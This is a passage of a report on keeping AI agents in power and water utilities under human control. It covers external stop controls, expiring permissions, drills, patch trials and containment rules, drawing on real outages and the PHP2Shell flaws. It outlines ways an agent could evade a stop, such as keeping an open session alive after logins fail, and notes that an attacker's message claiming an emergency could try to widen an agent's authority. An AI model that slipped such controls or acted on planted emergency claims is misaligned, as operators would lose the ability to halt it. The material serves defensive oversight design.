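where *p* is the chance that each channel fails and *β* the share of its failures that come from a common cause. Suppose each channel fails in 1% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, the reviewer loses both in 1 emergency out of 10,000. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, she loses both in about 11 out of 10,000. Buying a third channel on the same network would hardly improve that figure, whereas moving one of the existing two to a different network would.

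Security staff can reasonably object that an emergency login gives intruders another way in. Facebook concluded that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage, which is an easy choice to defend for a social network. A utility may have only minutes to respond, so it needs faster access, but it can limit what the emergency account can do. The account might let the reviewer only read measurements, stop the AI and operate a short list of switches, and any use of it might set off an alarm.

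### A stop control outside the AI

Telling an AI agent to stop is unreliable if the message has to travel through the agent's own software or the servers that run it. The stop control should instead block the agent's commands at a point between the agent and the equipment. In a substation, this could be a physical switch that cuts the link from the AI system to the breakers while leaving the operators' link connected. In a cloud service, it could be an access system in another provider's data centre that refuses the agent's requests.

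Cutting off the agent's login may not be enough to stop it. During Cloudflare's November outage, most new logins to its access service failed, but sessions that were already open kept working. In a system with a similar design, an agent that had logged in before the outage could keep acting while a reviewer who had logged out could not get back in. The stop control therefore has to end open sessions as well as prevent new ones.

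Stopping the AI must also leave fixed-rule protection running and hand any continuous task to conventional control. If the AI has been adjusting voltage every minute, cutting it off without a replacement lets the voltage drift. Stopping it halfway through a switching plan can also be dangerous, so the plan should mark the steps after which the grid is in a safe state. The reviewer can then stop the AI immediately or let it finish the next marked step.

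### A second source of measurements

Two screens that draw on the same server count as one source, so the second source should take a few important readings, such as frequency, voltage and main breaker positions, straight from the instruments. FirstEnergy had some directly connected charts that worked all afternoon, but they showed mainly frequency, from which operators could learn little about the lines the company was losing. A neighbouring control room is another good source if someone has agreed beforehand what to do when its readings conflict with the operator's own.

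A simple rule is to trust neither, and to suspend the AI's authority to act in that area, until someone has checked the equipment. Under this rule, AEP's call at 14:32 would have led to a check of the breakers at the Star substation more than half an hour before Harding–Chamberlin failed. A faulty sensor could lead to a useful system being suspended, but the designer can limit this by suspending only the actions that depend on the disputed reading.

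The alarms need constant testing. Once a minute, a device outside the control system could create a harmless test alarm and check that it reaches the operator's screen. If two in a row failed to appear, the device would sound a buzzer. In Ohio, where 88 minutes passed before an operator reported the alarm failure to IT staff, this test would have revealed it within about two minutes. Every reading should also show when it was last updated, because a frozen value looks the same as a steady one.

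### When the AI loses contact with its reviewer

The AI system should treat a reviewer who can see a request but has not answered it differently from one who has lost her connection. This matters most for a veto window, where an action proceeds unless the reviewer objects, because her silence cannot be taken as consent if her connection is down.

| Authority | What the AI system does when contact fails |
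|---|---|
| Advice only | Marks its proposals as out of date |
| Prior approval | Does not act, and cancels approvals it has not yet used |
| Veto window | Stops the countdown, and acts only if the action also qualifies to run without approval |
| No approval needed | Continues within its limits for a set time, then moves to a safe state |

One way to enforce this is to give the AI permission that expires. Every minute, the review channel might renew the permission for the next five minutes, and a device next to the equipment would block any command that arrived after the permission expired. This would stop the AI even when nobody can send a stop command. If the AI can switch equipment at most once every two minutes, it can take no more than three actions after losing contact. A shorter permission would allow fewer actions, but a brief network fault could then disable the AI during a storm.

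Facebook's DNS servers had a stated rule for what to do when they lost contact, and it failed because every server followed it at once. Suppose an AI system runs batteries at 20 sites, each supplying 10 megawatts, and each site shuts down when it loses contact. A failure of their shared network would then remove 200 megawatts from the grid within seconds. Engineers could instead set a different delay for each site in advance, so that the sites shut down one at a time without needing the network to coordinate. Engineers should simulate all the sites losing contact together before they approve the shutdown rule.

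### Unfinished work after the Microsoft 365 outage

Restoring the tools requires new decisions, as the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 showed. The cause was a defect that engineers had introduced in July while fixing the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's office services. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) reports Microsoft's statement that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents were involved.

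About 15 hours before the outage, a routine transfer moved traffic from Teams, the chat and meeting service, onto the servers that also handled Exchange Online, the email service. Nearly 14% of those servers' capacity was already out of service. As US traffic peaked, the defect made some servers stop responding, and the system sent their requests to the rest. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna describes a "cascading failure from server to server". More than 80% of the servers eventually stopped responding. At 80%, with demand unchanged, each remaining server would have had to handle five times its normal load.

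International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports active impact from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day. Restarted servers failed again when the waiting requests reached them, so engineers repaired them in groups and let traffic back gradually. Facebook had also restored its services in stages, because a sudden rise in power use could have damaged its systems. Customers trying to log back in to Cloudflare after the main repair overloaded its dashboard for another 50 minutes.

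Administrators lost some of their tools. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) lists the security product Defender and pages of the admin centre among the affected services. OpenAI and Anthropic reported errors in the connectors that let their AI systems use Microsoft 365. An agent could therefore have received an error mid-task that did not show whether its last request had gone through.

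The Eurasia Review opinion article *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* gives a hypothetical example. A hospital's purchasing agent orders medical supplies just before the connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. An employee phones the supplier and learns the boxes are already on a truck. When the connection returns, the agent's record still shows the order as unconfirmed, so an automatic retry would buy everything twice. Cancelling all unfinished orders would be no better, because some may never have reached the supplier.

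El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended the retry period for email from 24 to 48 hours and found no business messages permanently lost. Microsoft could safely keep retrying because a duplicate email is usually just a nuisance, but repeating a command on infrastructure can do real damage.

The wording of a command affects how risky it is to retry. "Open breaker 12" does nothing if the breaker is already open, whereas "disconnect another 60 megawatts" cuts off more customers each time. Giving every command a unique number helps because the equipment can reject a command it has already carried out. This protection fails if the equipment deletes its list of numbers after an hour and the outage lasts a day. It also cannot detect that an operator has already done the same job by hand.

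Even a harmless-looking repeat may be wrong by the time the connection returns. Suppose an agent received approval to close breaker 12 and then lost contact. During the outage, a crew started work on the line. The command may never have run, but the approval rested on conditions that no longer hold. Before allowing any retry, staff should

1. list every action that the agent requested but could not confirm;
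2. check the equipment or the other party's records, rather than the agent's own log;
3. add whatever people did by hand or by phone during the outage;
4. cancel the old approvals, and have the agent make a new proposal for anything still needed.

Checking 40 unconfirmed actions at three minutes each would take one person two hours. The agent can help by gathering the records, but it should have read-only access until the list is complete. After that, it can return to making proposals, then to acting with prior approval, and finally to its previous authority. At each stage, someone who uses the system should confirm that it works, a confirmation FirstEnergy's IT staff did not get.

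The council in Hamilton, New Zealand, took a similar approach after the Microsoft outage. According to Eurasia Review, it kept its online payment and application services closed over the weekend, checked them and reopened them one by one. They were all running again by Monday afternoon. The delay was tolerable because residents could still pay at the counter. A hospital waiting for supplies would have to check and release its urgent orders first.

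### A drill with the tools cut off

None of these arrangements is reliable until people have used them under pressure. Facebook regularly ran "storm" drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. These helped its engineers restore traffic safely after its 2021 outage, but no drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone. A control room should therefore list the tools it depends on and pick one at random to disable in each drill, sometimes two.

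In the following simulator exercise, an overloaded line will disconnect after 30 minutes. Relieving it by hand takes 10 minutes, so the decision has to be made by minute 20.

| Minute | What the trainer does | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Freezes the alarm list but leaves it on the screen | Notice that it has stopped |
| 4 | Disconnects another line, then phones as a neighbour to report it | Check the breaker through the second source |
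| 6 | Has the AI propose a plan that relies on the lost line | Reject the plan |
| 8 | Cuts the normal login | Stop the AI, use the emergency login and switch to manual operation |
| 60 | Restores everything, with one earlier AI command still unconfirmed | Find out whether it ran before allowing a retry |

The trainer should record when the crew rejects the wrong plan, orders the right one, presses the stop control and has the grid stable without the AI. The utility should set the pass marks from the time available, not from what its crews managed last year. For this drill they might be:

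| Test | Pass |
|---|---|
| Alarm failure | Someone identifies it by minute 3 |
| Wrong plan | The crew rejects it and can name the line it wrongly relies on |
| Stop control | No AI command reaches the simulated equipment more than 10 seconds after someone uses it |
| Decision | The crew orders a workable plan by minute 20 |
| Manual operation | The overload is gone by minute 30, and the grid stays within its limits until minute 60 |
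| Return to service | The unconfirmed action takes effect exactly once, if it is still needed |

A crew should have to pass every test, since a quick decision is no use if the stop control does not work. A single pass is weak evidence, because even after ten passes in a row the true failure rate could be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence, assuming the drills are independent). Measuring how many mistakes a reviewer catches requires the larger test described earlier, because one planted error per drill is far too few.

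On a quiet day, staff should practise with the real backup power, phones and login, and press the real stop control while the AI is only giving advice. A simulator cannot show them that the satellite phone has no signal inside the control room, or that the only person who knows the emergency code has retired. The night shift should practise too, since it usually has fewer people.

The staff on duty also have to be able to run the grid manually. If the AI normally makes 30 small voltage adjustments an hour and each takes three minutes by hand, switching it off creates 90 minutes of work every hour, which is more than one operator can do. The utility can bring in a second person or run the grid with wider margins so that it needs fewer adjustments. For actions that must happen within a second, the fallback has to be conventional protection equipment that engineers have kept installed and tested.

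## Reviewing cyber defence actions and urgent patches

Unlike a storm, a cyberattack forces a utility's staff to decide whether security software may isolate a computer or an account automatically, and whether an urgent fix may skip staged release. In a staged release, engineers install a change on a few machines and check that these still work before installing it on the rest. Waiting gives an intruder more time in both cases, but a faulty fix can stop every machine that receives it, while wrongly isolating a laptop disrupts one person's work for an afternoon.

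### How fast attackers move

An intruder in one computer usually tries to reach others, and a reviewer has to isolate the first computer before that happens. Most public measurements of how long intruders take to spread come from security vendors. CrowdStrike, one of the largest, put the average for criminal intrusions at 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest took less than a minute in both years. CrowdStrike sells software that responds quickly, and its figures cover only intrusions it observed. The figures still suggest that an analyst who needs half an hour to answer a night-time alarm will often be too late.

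Attackers have also become faster at exploiting newly discovered flaws. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that a demonstration of an attack used to take roughly a month or two to appear, and criminals' ready-made tools took another month or two to include it. He said each step now takes hours or days. But attackers have historically exploited only about 5 or 6% of flaws, and he sees no sign that the share is rising. Most patches can therefore go through a normal release, though it is hard to recognise the few that can't.

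### Isolating a machine or an account

Security software can cut a computer off from the network but leave one connection open so that the security team can inspect and reconnect it. It can also disable an account and end its open sessions. Under the sorting procedure for unreviewed actions, isolating an office laptop is a good candidate because it affects one person and an analyst can reverse it within minutes. However, the software raises many false alarms, which can trigger isolation unnecessarily.

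An invented example shows why a utility can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose the software isolates 20 laptops a month, and only one has a real intruder. The other 19 employees lose two hours each, or 38 hours in total. Suppose also that if the software waited for an analyst, one real intrusion in 50 would spread through the office and 400 people would each lose a week's work, or 16,000 hours in total. Acting at once then saves an average of 320 hours a month, far more than the 38 hours lost to false alarms.

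The result reverses for a server that all 400 people use. A false alarm that isolates the server for two hours wastes 800 hours of work, so one a month would outweigh the benefit. Even if the software is equally accurate in both cases, isolating a shared server affects many more people than isolating a laptop, so the two need separate permissions.

Disabling an account that many programs share can stop all of them. If an intruder is using the account of the operator on duty, who is also the reviewer, disabling it to remove the intruder also locks her out unless she has a separate emergency login.

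A learned detector may notice intrusions that fixed rules miss, and an AI agent could trace an intruder through several systems before choosing what to isolate. Neither should be able to expand its own authority. The network equipment and the login system can keep a list of protected machines and accounts and refuse any automatic order to isolate them.

### PHP2Shell, from discovery to release

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

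The developers first saw signs of the problem in 2024, after an outside audit. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that they said they tried several fixes but feared the effects of publishing a wrong one, and the work stalled repeatedly. Every option had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). Nobody had yet found a practical attack, so the team prioritised clearer problems.

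Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that AI helped to find a flaw in PHP. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, at the request of the PHP Foundation, which supports the language. A Calif researcher found a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI's researchers found the flaw the same day. The fix took two months because it required major changes to PHP's core. The Foundation used AI to check reports and group duplicates, but says that a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

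The developers planned to publish the fix on 22 October and gave it to Linux distributors and other suppliers in advance. Most of the times below come from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which combines the web-security vendor's traffic records with the Foundation's account.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers leak, with a wrong severity score and release time |
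| 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |
| 24 October | Decoy servers record the first confirmed break-in |
| 26 October | The US agency CISA lists both flaws as exploited |

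Chainguard had received the fix early so that its customers could update promptly at the agreed time. The Foundation complained that publishing it six hours ahead let attackers study the fix while other users were still waiting (Mynavi News, *PHP重大な脆弱性*, 2026). Early publication may have helped some attackers, but it did not start the scanning, which Fastly had already seen for nearly four hours.

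The time available for review depended heavily on which event it was measured from. Eight hours passed between the video and the first named tool, and three days between the fix and the first confirmed break-in. But Amazon dates one attempt to four days before the fix. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. An operator who waits for a confirmed attack before starting an urgent review may therefore start too late.

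### Patch now or go offline

On the day of the release, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to take affected systems offline if they could not update right away. CISA had not yet seen any exploitation, though the NSA expected it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used softer wording, advising that organisations "should consider taking the system offline" if they could not fix it immediately, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*.

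Many organisations had no quick way to comply except by going offline. PHP no longer supports version 8.1 or anything older, although its developers issued minimal fixes for three older versions. They also listed temporary settings in PHP's *News Archive* (2026) and warned that none would make a server safe. One setting removed PHP's own memory limit. This closed one route for an attacker but let a faulty program use up the server's memory, so even the temporary measure needed review.

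Some Dutch and Finnish agencies went offline before the fix was available, according to The Business Times' *Government websites in Europe go dark as software flaw sparks security scramble*. The Straits Times' *Governments, companies take websites offline over PHP flaws* also lists shutdowns of public websites at the Port of Rotterdam, Dutch hospitals and French local government, and of online services at Japan's tax agency and the brokerage Nomura. Officials in Germany and Finland described their shutdowns as precautions and knew of no successful attack. Australia's signals directorate took down the website that carried its guidance, so people could not read the advice there.

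CISA set a deadline five days later. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that federal civilian agencies had three days to fix the flaws and look for signs of a break-in. Finding every copy of PHP was part of the difficulty, because it runs inside many other products.

### What the haste cost and what it prevented

Nobody appears to have added up the disruption and extra work caused by PHP2Shell. Public services were unavailable while staff worked on them, and Japanese engineers stayed up overnight to install updates. Webglobe, a web-hosting company, updated the supported versions on its 1,200 servers in about three hours, according to Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, a promotional article. Customers' sites were briefly down during the restarts, and the oldest versions took until the next day. To avoid delaying the update, Webglobe also left out a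 little-used component of one old version, a second change that could itself have broken a customer's site.

The benefit is harder to estimate. On the first day, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont predicted "a mass of incidents" in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). About three weeks later, the consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that he knew of millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly on firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. The ITPro article, *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, reports that some experts now considered the threat overblown. To succeed, an attacker needed details of the particular server's memory layout, which were hard to discover without crashing PHP.

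Early reports of successful attacks were also unreliable. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim two days later. One researcher recorded 35 working attacks, but on decoy servers he had set up to make the attack easy.

Unpatched servers offer a rough test of whether the rush to patch prevented a disaster. Nearly a week after the leak, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 11.2 million PHP services running a fixed version and 32.5 million still running a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). If fast patching had been the main protection, attackers should have broken into many of the vulnerable services. As far as anyone knows, they did not, so the difficulty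 of the attack probably mattered more.

That comparison has several weaknesses. Distributors often fix PHP without changing its version number, so some of the 32.5 million were safe. The organisations that patched first may have been the most attractive targets. Break-ins can also take months to be discovered, as security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly points out in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

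Installing the fix within hours was still sensible, since it caused most organisations little disruption and nobody knew on 21 October how difficult the attack would be. The case for shutting down whole services looks weaker in hindsight, especially where staff could have updated them the same day. Much also depends on the service, since a port can lose its public website for a day without much harm, but a patient who can't reach a hospital's site may miss treatment.

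On 23 October, PHP's developers announced a third flaw but left it for the next regular release because an attack required an unusual combination of settings. They fixed it in November, along with six others that Network Security Magazine's *PHP Fixes 7 Critical Flaws* lists as critical. An operator that shut down its services for each such announcement would often be offline. In Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Publishes Mitigation Advice for New RCE Flaw*, security executive Mike Lyborg says the next bottleneck might be the handoff from the people who assess a risk to those who are allowed to change a live service.

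### Cloudflare's second change

Cloudflare had shown ten months earlier how an urgent fix can cause an outage. In December 2025 it was protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its web firewall inspected only the first 128 kilobytes of each request, so engineers began raising the limit to 1 megabyte to catch attacks placed later in the request. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the engineers released this change gradually, as they should have.

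During the rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool then and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. That second change went through a different system, which sent it to every server within seconds. On servers running an older version of Cloudflare's software, the change triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years, and those servers began returning error pages.

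The change went out at 08:47 on 5 December and reached the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

A gradual release of the second change would probably have exposed the error, but only if the first stage had lasted more than three minutes, which is how long the alerts took. That stage would also have needed to include servers running Cloudflare's older software, because the newer version did not have the error.

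The engineers used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, and followed the standard procedure, but nobody had applied it to that type of rule before. A reviewer who knew only that the kill switch had worked many times would have had little reason to object. The reviewer would have needed to ask whether anyone had used it on this type of rule, and how many servers the change would reach at once.

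Cloudflare had decided after a similar outage in November to add gradual release to the system that sent the second change, but had not finished the work. After the later outage, it stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The best-known failure of this kind, an older and larger one, occurred on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its security software. CrowdStrike often sent such files to help the software recognise new attacks. Customers could delay new versions of the software but not these files, which went to everyone at once.

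A bug in CrowdStrike's checking tool let the file through. The file made the software look for a 21st value where only 20 existed, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had crashed could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

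Cloudflare's servers could still receive instructions while failing, so the reversal took about a minute once it began. CrowdStrike's reversal could not reach computers that could no longer start. An engineer approving an urgent fix should therefore ask how to remove it from a machine in that state.

CrowdStrike had less excuse to rush because the file was a routine update. It later began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

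### What this means for fixes that AI writes or installs

No AI system made any of these decisions. AI models helped people find the PHP flaws, but people prepared the fix, chose when to release it and took websites offline. Neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike attributed its outage to AI. The cases therefore don't show how often an AI system would write a faulty fix or install a sound one incorrectly.

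The Cloudflare and CrowdStrike incidents show how much the harm from an error depends on the release system. Both errors were small, and would have done far less harm on 1% of the machines. The same would be true of a small error by an AI agent, so a utility can protect itself without knowing the agent's error rate by making it impossible for the agent to reach every machine at once.

AI is also likely to make urgent fixes more common. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects the number of bugs found by AI to increase sharply within months and has proposed a five-stage process for handling them. In the first stage, AI models would attack a new patch to look for ways around it. This is a good test of whether the patch stops attackers, but it would not show whether the patch breaks a billing system.

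OpenAI has also described a possible future in which software constantly scans the internet and either alerts the owners of vulnerable sites or patches them itself. Patching a site from outside would bypass the owner's staged release. The scanner could detect that a server was vulnerable, but not that an old program on it would fail after the update.

### Is an hour's trial worth the delay?

Daniel described the trade-off in the AFP interview as a 1% risk that a patch breaks something against the risk of an attack costing $50 million. Those two numbers aren't enough for a decision, because a trial only delays the patch. The trial is worthwhile when

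*p × c × (1 − r) × B > h × t × L*

where *p* is the chance that the fix is faulty, *c* the chance that a trial reveals the fault, *r* the share of machines in the trial and *B* the harm if a faulty fix reaches every machine. On the other side, *h* is the chance per hour that an attacker breaks in through an unpatched machine, *t* the length of the trial in hours and *L* the harm from a break-in.

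Daniel's figures are a 1% chance that the fix is faulty and a $50 million loss from a break-in. If a faulty fix on every machine would cost $10 million, a trial that covers 5% of the machines and reveals 80% of faults prevents an average loss of $76,000. An hour's trial is worthwhile unless the chance of a break-in during that hour is greater than about 1 in 660. A full day's trial is worthwhile only if the hourly chance is below about 1 in 16,000.

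Nobody could have known the hourly chance of a PHP2Shell attack on 21 October, but an operator can reduce that chance. A firewall rule that blocks outside access to the affected service for an hour is a holding action that gives the operator time to trial the patch. If a manager still decides to skip the trial, that is an emergency exception and needs a stated end.

### False emergencies

An attacker can exploit the defenders' urgency. They can invent an emergency, for example by sending staff a warning about a serious flaw with malware attached as the "fix". They can also trigger automatic containment, so that the utility's own software shuts down the service they wanted to stop. Or they can set off a burst of false alarms to occupy the reviewers during a real intrusion elsewhere.

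PHP2Shell led to many false alarms that nobody had planned. Fastly examined two patterns that people were using to detect the attack. In the hour it measured, 98.6% of the matches for one and 99.9% for the other came from an unrelated campaign against React. About a third of the requests from tools named after PHP2Shell were self-labelled as defensive checks. Lists of addresses to block included ordinary home and mobile connections, so using the lists would have cut off real users.

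If a utility had let its software isolate any web server that received a request matching one of those patterns, anyone on the internet could have shut down its website with a single request. Automatic isolation should depend on evidence that an attacker has gained some access, which an outsider can't produce merely by probing the server. CISA advised watching for PHP processes that open a command shell or download tools, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*.

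An AI agent that reads emails or logs also reads whatever an attacker has put in them, so a message claiming that the plant is under attack should never widen what the agent may do. Staff should confirm a claimed emergency by calling a number they already have. They should download fixes only from the usual source and check the supplier's digital signature before installing them. These checks take a few minutes and should stay compulsory in an emergency.

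### A containment policy for a water utility

Suppose a water utility has 400 office computers and a control room that runs its pumping stations and treatment works. An AI system watches the network and can order isolations. The utility might set its authority like this:

| What to cut off | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| An office laptop or ordinary staff account | The AI system, at once | At most 10 an hour |
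| The data feed from the plant to the office | The AI system, at once | Tests have shown that the plant runs without it |
| A supplier's remote access | The AI system, at once | If the supplier is in the middle of a change, an operator decides |
| A shared office server | A security analyst | If nobody answers in 10 minutes, the system blocks only the server's access to the plant |
| The link to a pumping station | The operator | She has checked the station's settings and the water level |
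| The chlorine dosing controller | The operator | A technician is on site |

The cap of 10 limits the damage from a false alarm to 2.5% of the office computers. An attacker could use up the cap deliberately, so the system should also call an analyst when it reaches the cap. The analyst can then raise the cap or cut the whole office network off from the plant.

The utility has to test that last step before relying on it. In May 2021, criminals attacked the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut down the pipeline for about five days as a precaution. A water utility should know whether it can keep pumping without its office network, including whether the control room depends on the office login system.

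An operator should review any decision to cut the link to a pumping station, because cutting it removes her view of the station along with the intruder's access. Suppose the system detects strange commands being sent to a station that fills a town's water tower. If the station's local controller is working properly, it will keep the tower filled without the link. Even if the pumps stop, a full tower like the one in the earlier example holds nearly eight hours of water, which is plenty of time to send a technician. But if the intruder has already changed the controller's settings, cutting the link leaves the wrong settings in place and prevents the operator from correcting them. She should read the settings first, correct them if she can, and then cut the link.

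Wrong settings are more dangerous in chlorine dosing because too much or too little chlorine could make people ill. The utility should fit a separate device with fixed limits that stops the dosing pump if the chlorine level is too high and raises an alarm if it is too low. The technician can then measure the water on site before anyone disconnects the controller.

Now suppose a supplier publishes an urgent fix for software on all 400 office computers. The utility could try it like this:

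| Minute | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Block outside access to the affected software, and check the fix's digital signature |
| 10 | Install it on 20 computers, including the oldest and at least one of each type |
| 15 | Restart them and test logging in, taking a payment and sending out a repair crew |
| 45 | An engineer reviews the results and every other change made since minute 0 |
| 50 | Install it on 100 more |
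| 60 | Install it on the rest if no new fault has appeared |

If any of the 20 computers fails to restart, the release stops until the engineer knows why. A fault that affects a quarter of all computers would almost certainly show up among 20 chosen at random. One that affects only 2% would show up about a third of the time, which is why the trial deliberately includes one computer of each type. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have failed this trial within minutes. The defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage would probably have passed, since it caused no major failure for about four months.

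An AI agent could install the fix and run the tests, but separate software should enforce the stages and hold the release until the engineer approves it at minute 45. Any other change the agent proposes, such as turning off a tool that no longer works, needs its own trial on the same 20 computers.

The plant's controllers should not follow this timetable. The operator can block the network path to the affected software while the supplier confirms that the fix suits that controller model, and engineers can test it on a spare controller. The first live installation should be at one pumping station, with the tower full and a technician beside the pumps.

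## Writing emergency exceptions that end

A manager who skips the trial of an urgent patch is using an emergency exception. An exception is easy to start because everyone can see the emergency, but harder to end because by then people are tired and used to working without the control. Some existing rules for power grids and AI let the organisation that benefits from an exception set its end date.

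### NERC's exceptional circumstances

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards cover the security of the computers that control the grid, and they include an exception for what NERC calls CIP Exceptional Circumstance. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Exceptional Circumstances* (2018), a column by Lew Folkerth of one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, quotes the definition in full. A situation qualifies if it involves or threatens one of these conditions, or a similar one, and the condition affects safety or the reliability of the grid:

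- a risk of injury or death
- a natural disaster
- civil unrest
- an existing or imminent failure of hardware, software or equipment
- a cyber incident that requires emergency assistance
- a response by the emergency services
- the use of a mutual assistance agreement, under which utilities lend each other crews
- a large-scale shortage of available staff

Bad planning does not qualify for an emergency exception. Folkerth's examples include a utility that leaves too little time to test a new system and one that loses its security logs because it bought too little disk space.

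In 2018, a utility could relax its controls in six areas during an exceptional circumstance: training people in security before they receive access, authorising that access, escorting and logging visitors, keeping security logs, testing the most critical new systems for vulnerabilities before use, and checking laptops and other devices that staff connect temporarily. NERC has since revised the standards, and FERC (2026) approved 11 new versions in March. These become mandatory in 2028, although utilities can adopt them sooner. The revision changed 18 defined terms, but not "exceptional circumstance". However, NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) describes the new versions as clarifying how the exception works, so a utility should check these six areas against the version it follows.

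None of the six areas concerns a person's approval of a control action, and neither the definition nor the list mentions AI. The exception therefore does not permit a utility to let an AI system switch lines without review, but it can weaken review indirectly. A utility could put a new system that runs an AI agent into service without the usual vulnerability test, or lose the security logs that would show what the agent did. The access rules were written for people, such as a borrowed repair crew that has no time for training. A software agent cannot take the training, and it may keep its password long after the crew has left.

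The utility declares the circumstance itself. NERC requires the utility's security policy to cover declaring and responding to one, but sets no maximum duration. Folkerth recommends that the policy name who can declare it, who approves ending it and what records to keep. The records should give the reason, the dates, the actions taken and the repairs made afterwards. For example, if a visiting crew received passwords for a substation, the utility should change them after the emergency. He also recommends informally telling the regional body's enforcement staff about the circumstance, which suggests that the standards do not require it.

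Folkerth's column allows a utility to declare the circumstance after the emergency has ended. That is reasonable for a crew busy saving lives, but it would be a bad rule for an AI system, because a manager could use it to excuse whatever the software had done. He also advises utilities to find and fix any lapses before closing the exception, since they may have to report lapses they discover later. This encourages a careful clean-up but also gives the utility a reason to keep the exception open. A better rule would end the extra access as soon as the emergency ends and give the utility a separate, fixed period to find and fix lapses.

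Exceptions also tend to spread to new controls. NERC's *Comment Report* (2017) collects 51 sets of responses to a proposal to extend the exception to further requirements, including event logging and checks before changes. There are good reasons to let a crew work while a logging server is down. But investigators need the logs to learn why an AI system opened a breaker, so an exception for AI actions should never waive logging.

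### Authority to cut off customers

Grid operators can shed load without a special declaration. Under NERC's standard TOP-001, each transmission operator must act to keep its part of the grid reliable, either directly or by instructing others. A company that receives such an instruction must follow it unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The companies give this authority to the staff on shift, who can disconnect a city district without first phoning an executive. After the 2003 blackout, the official investigators recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines.

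The operator can act without a manager's permission for as long as the emergency requires. The record consists mainly of control-room logs and recorded phone calls. When operators manually shed 100 megawatts or more of load, NERC's event-reporting standard also requires a report within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day, whichever is later. Europe's network code on emergencies requires more explanation. A transmission operator that manually disconnects customers must report within 30 days why and how it did so and what the effects were.

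The American standards do not address whether an AI system may use this authority. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so software cannot issue one by itself. But a company can also act directly, and the standards do not settle whether that includes an AI system opening the company's own breakers. Automatic load shedding has long opened breakers, though with fixed settings. A utility should not treat its operators' broad authority as permission for software to use the same discretion.

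### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI that forms part of regulated products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

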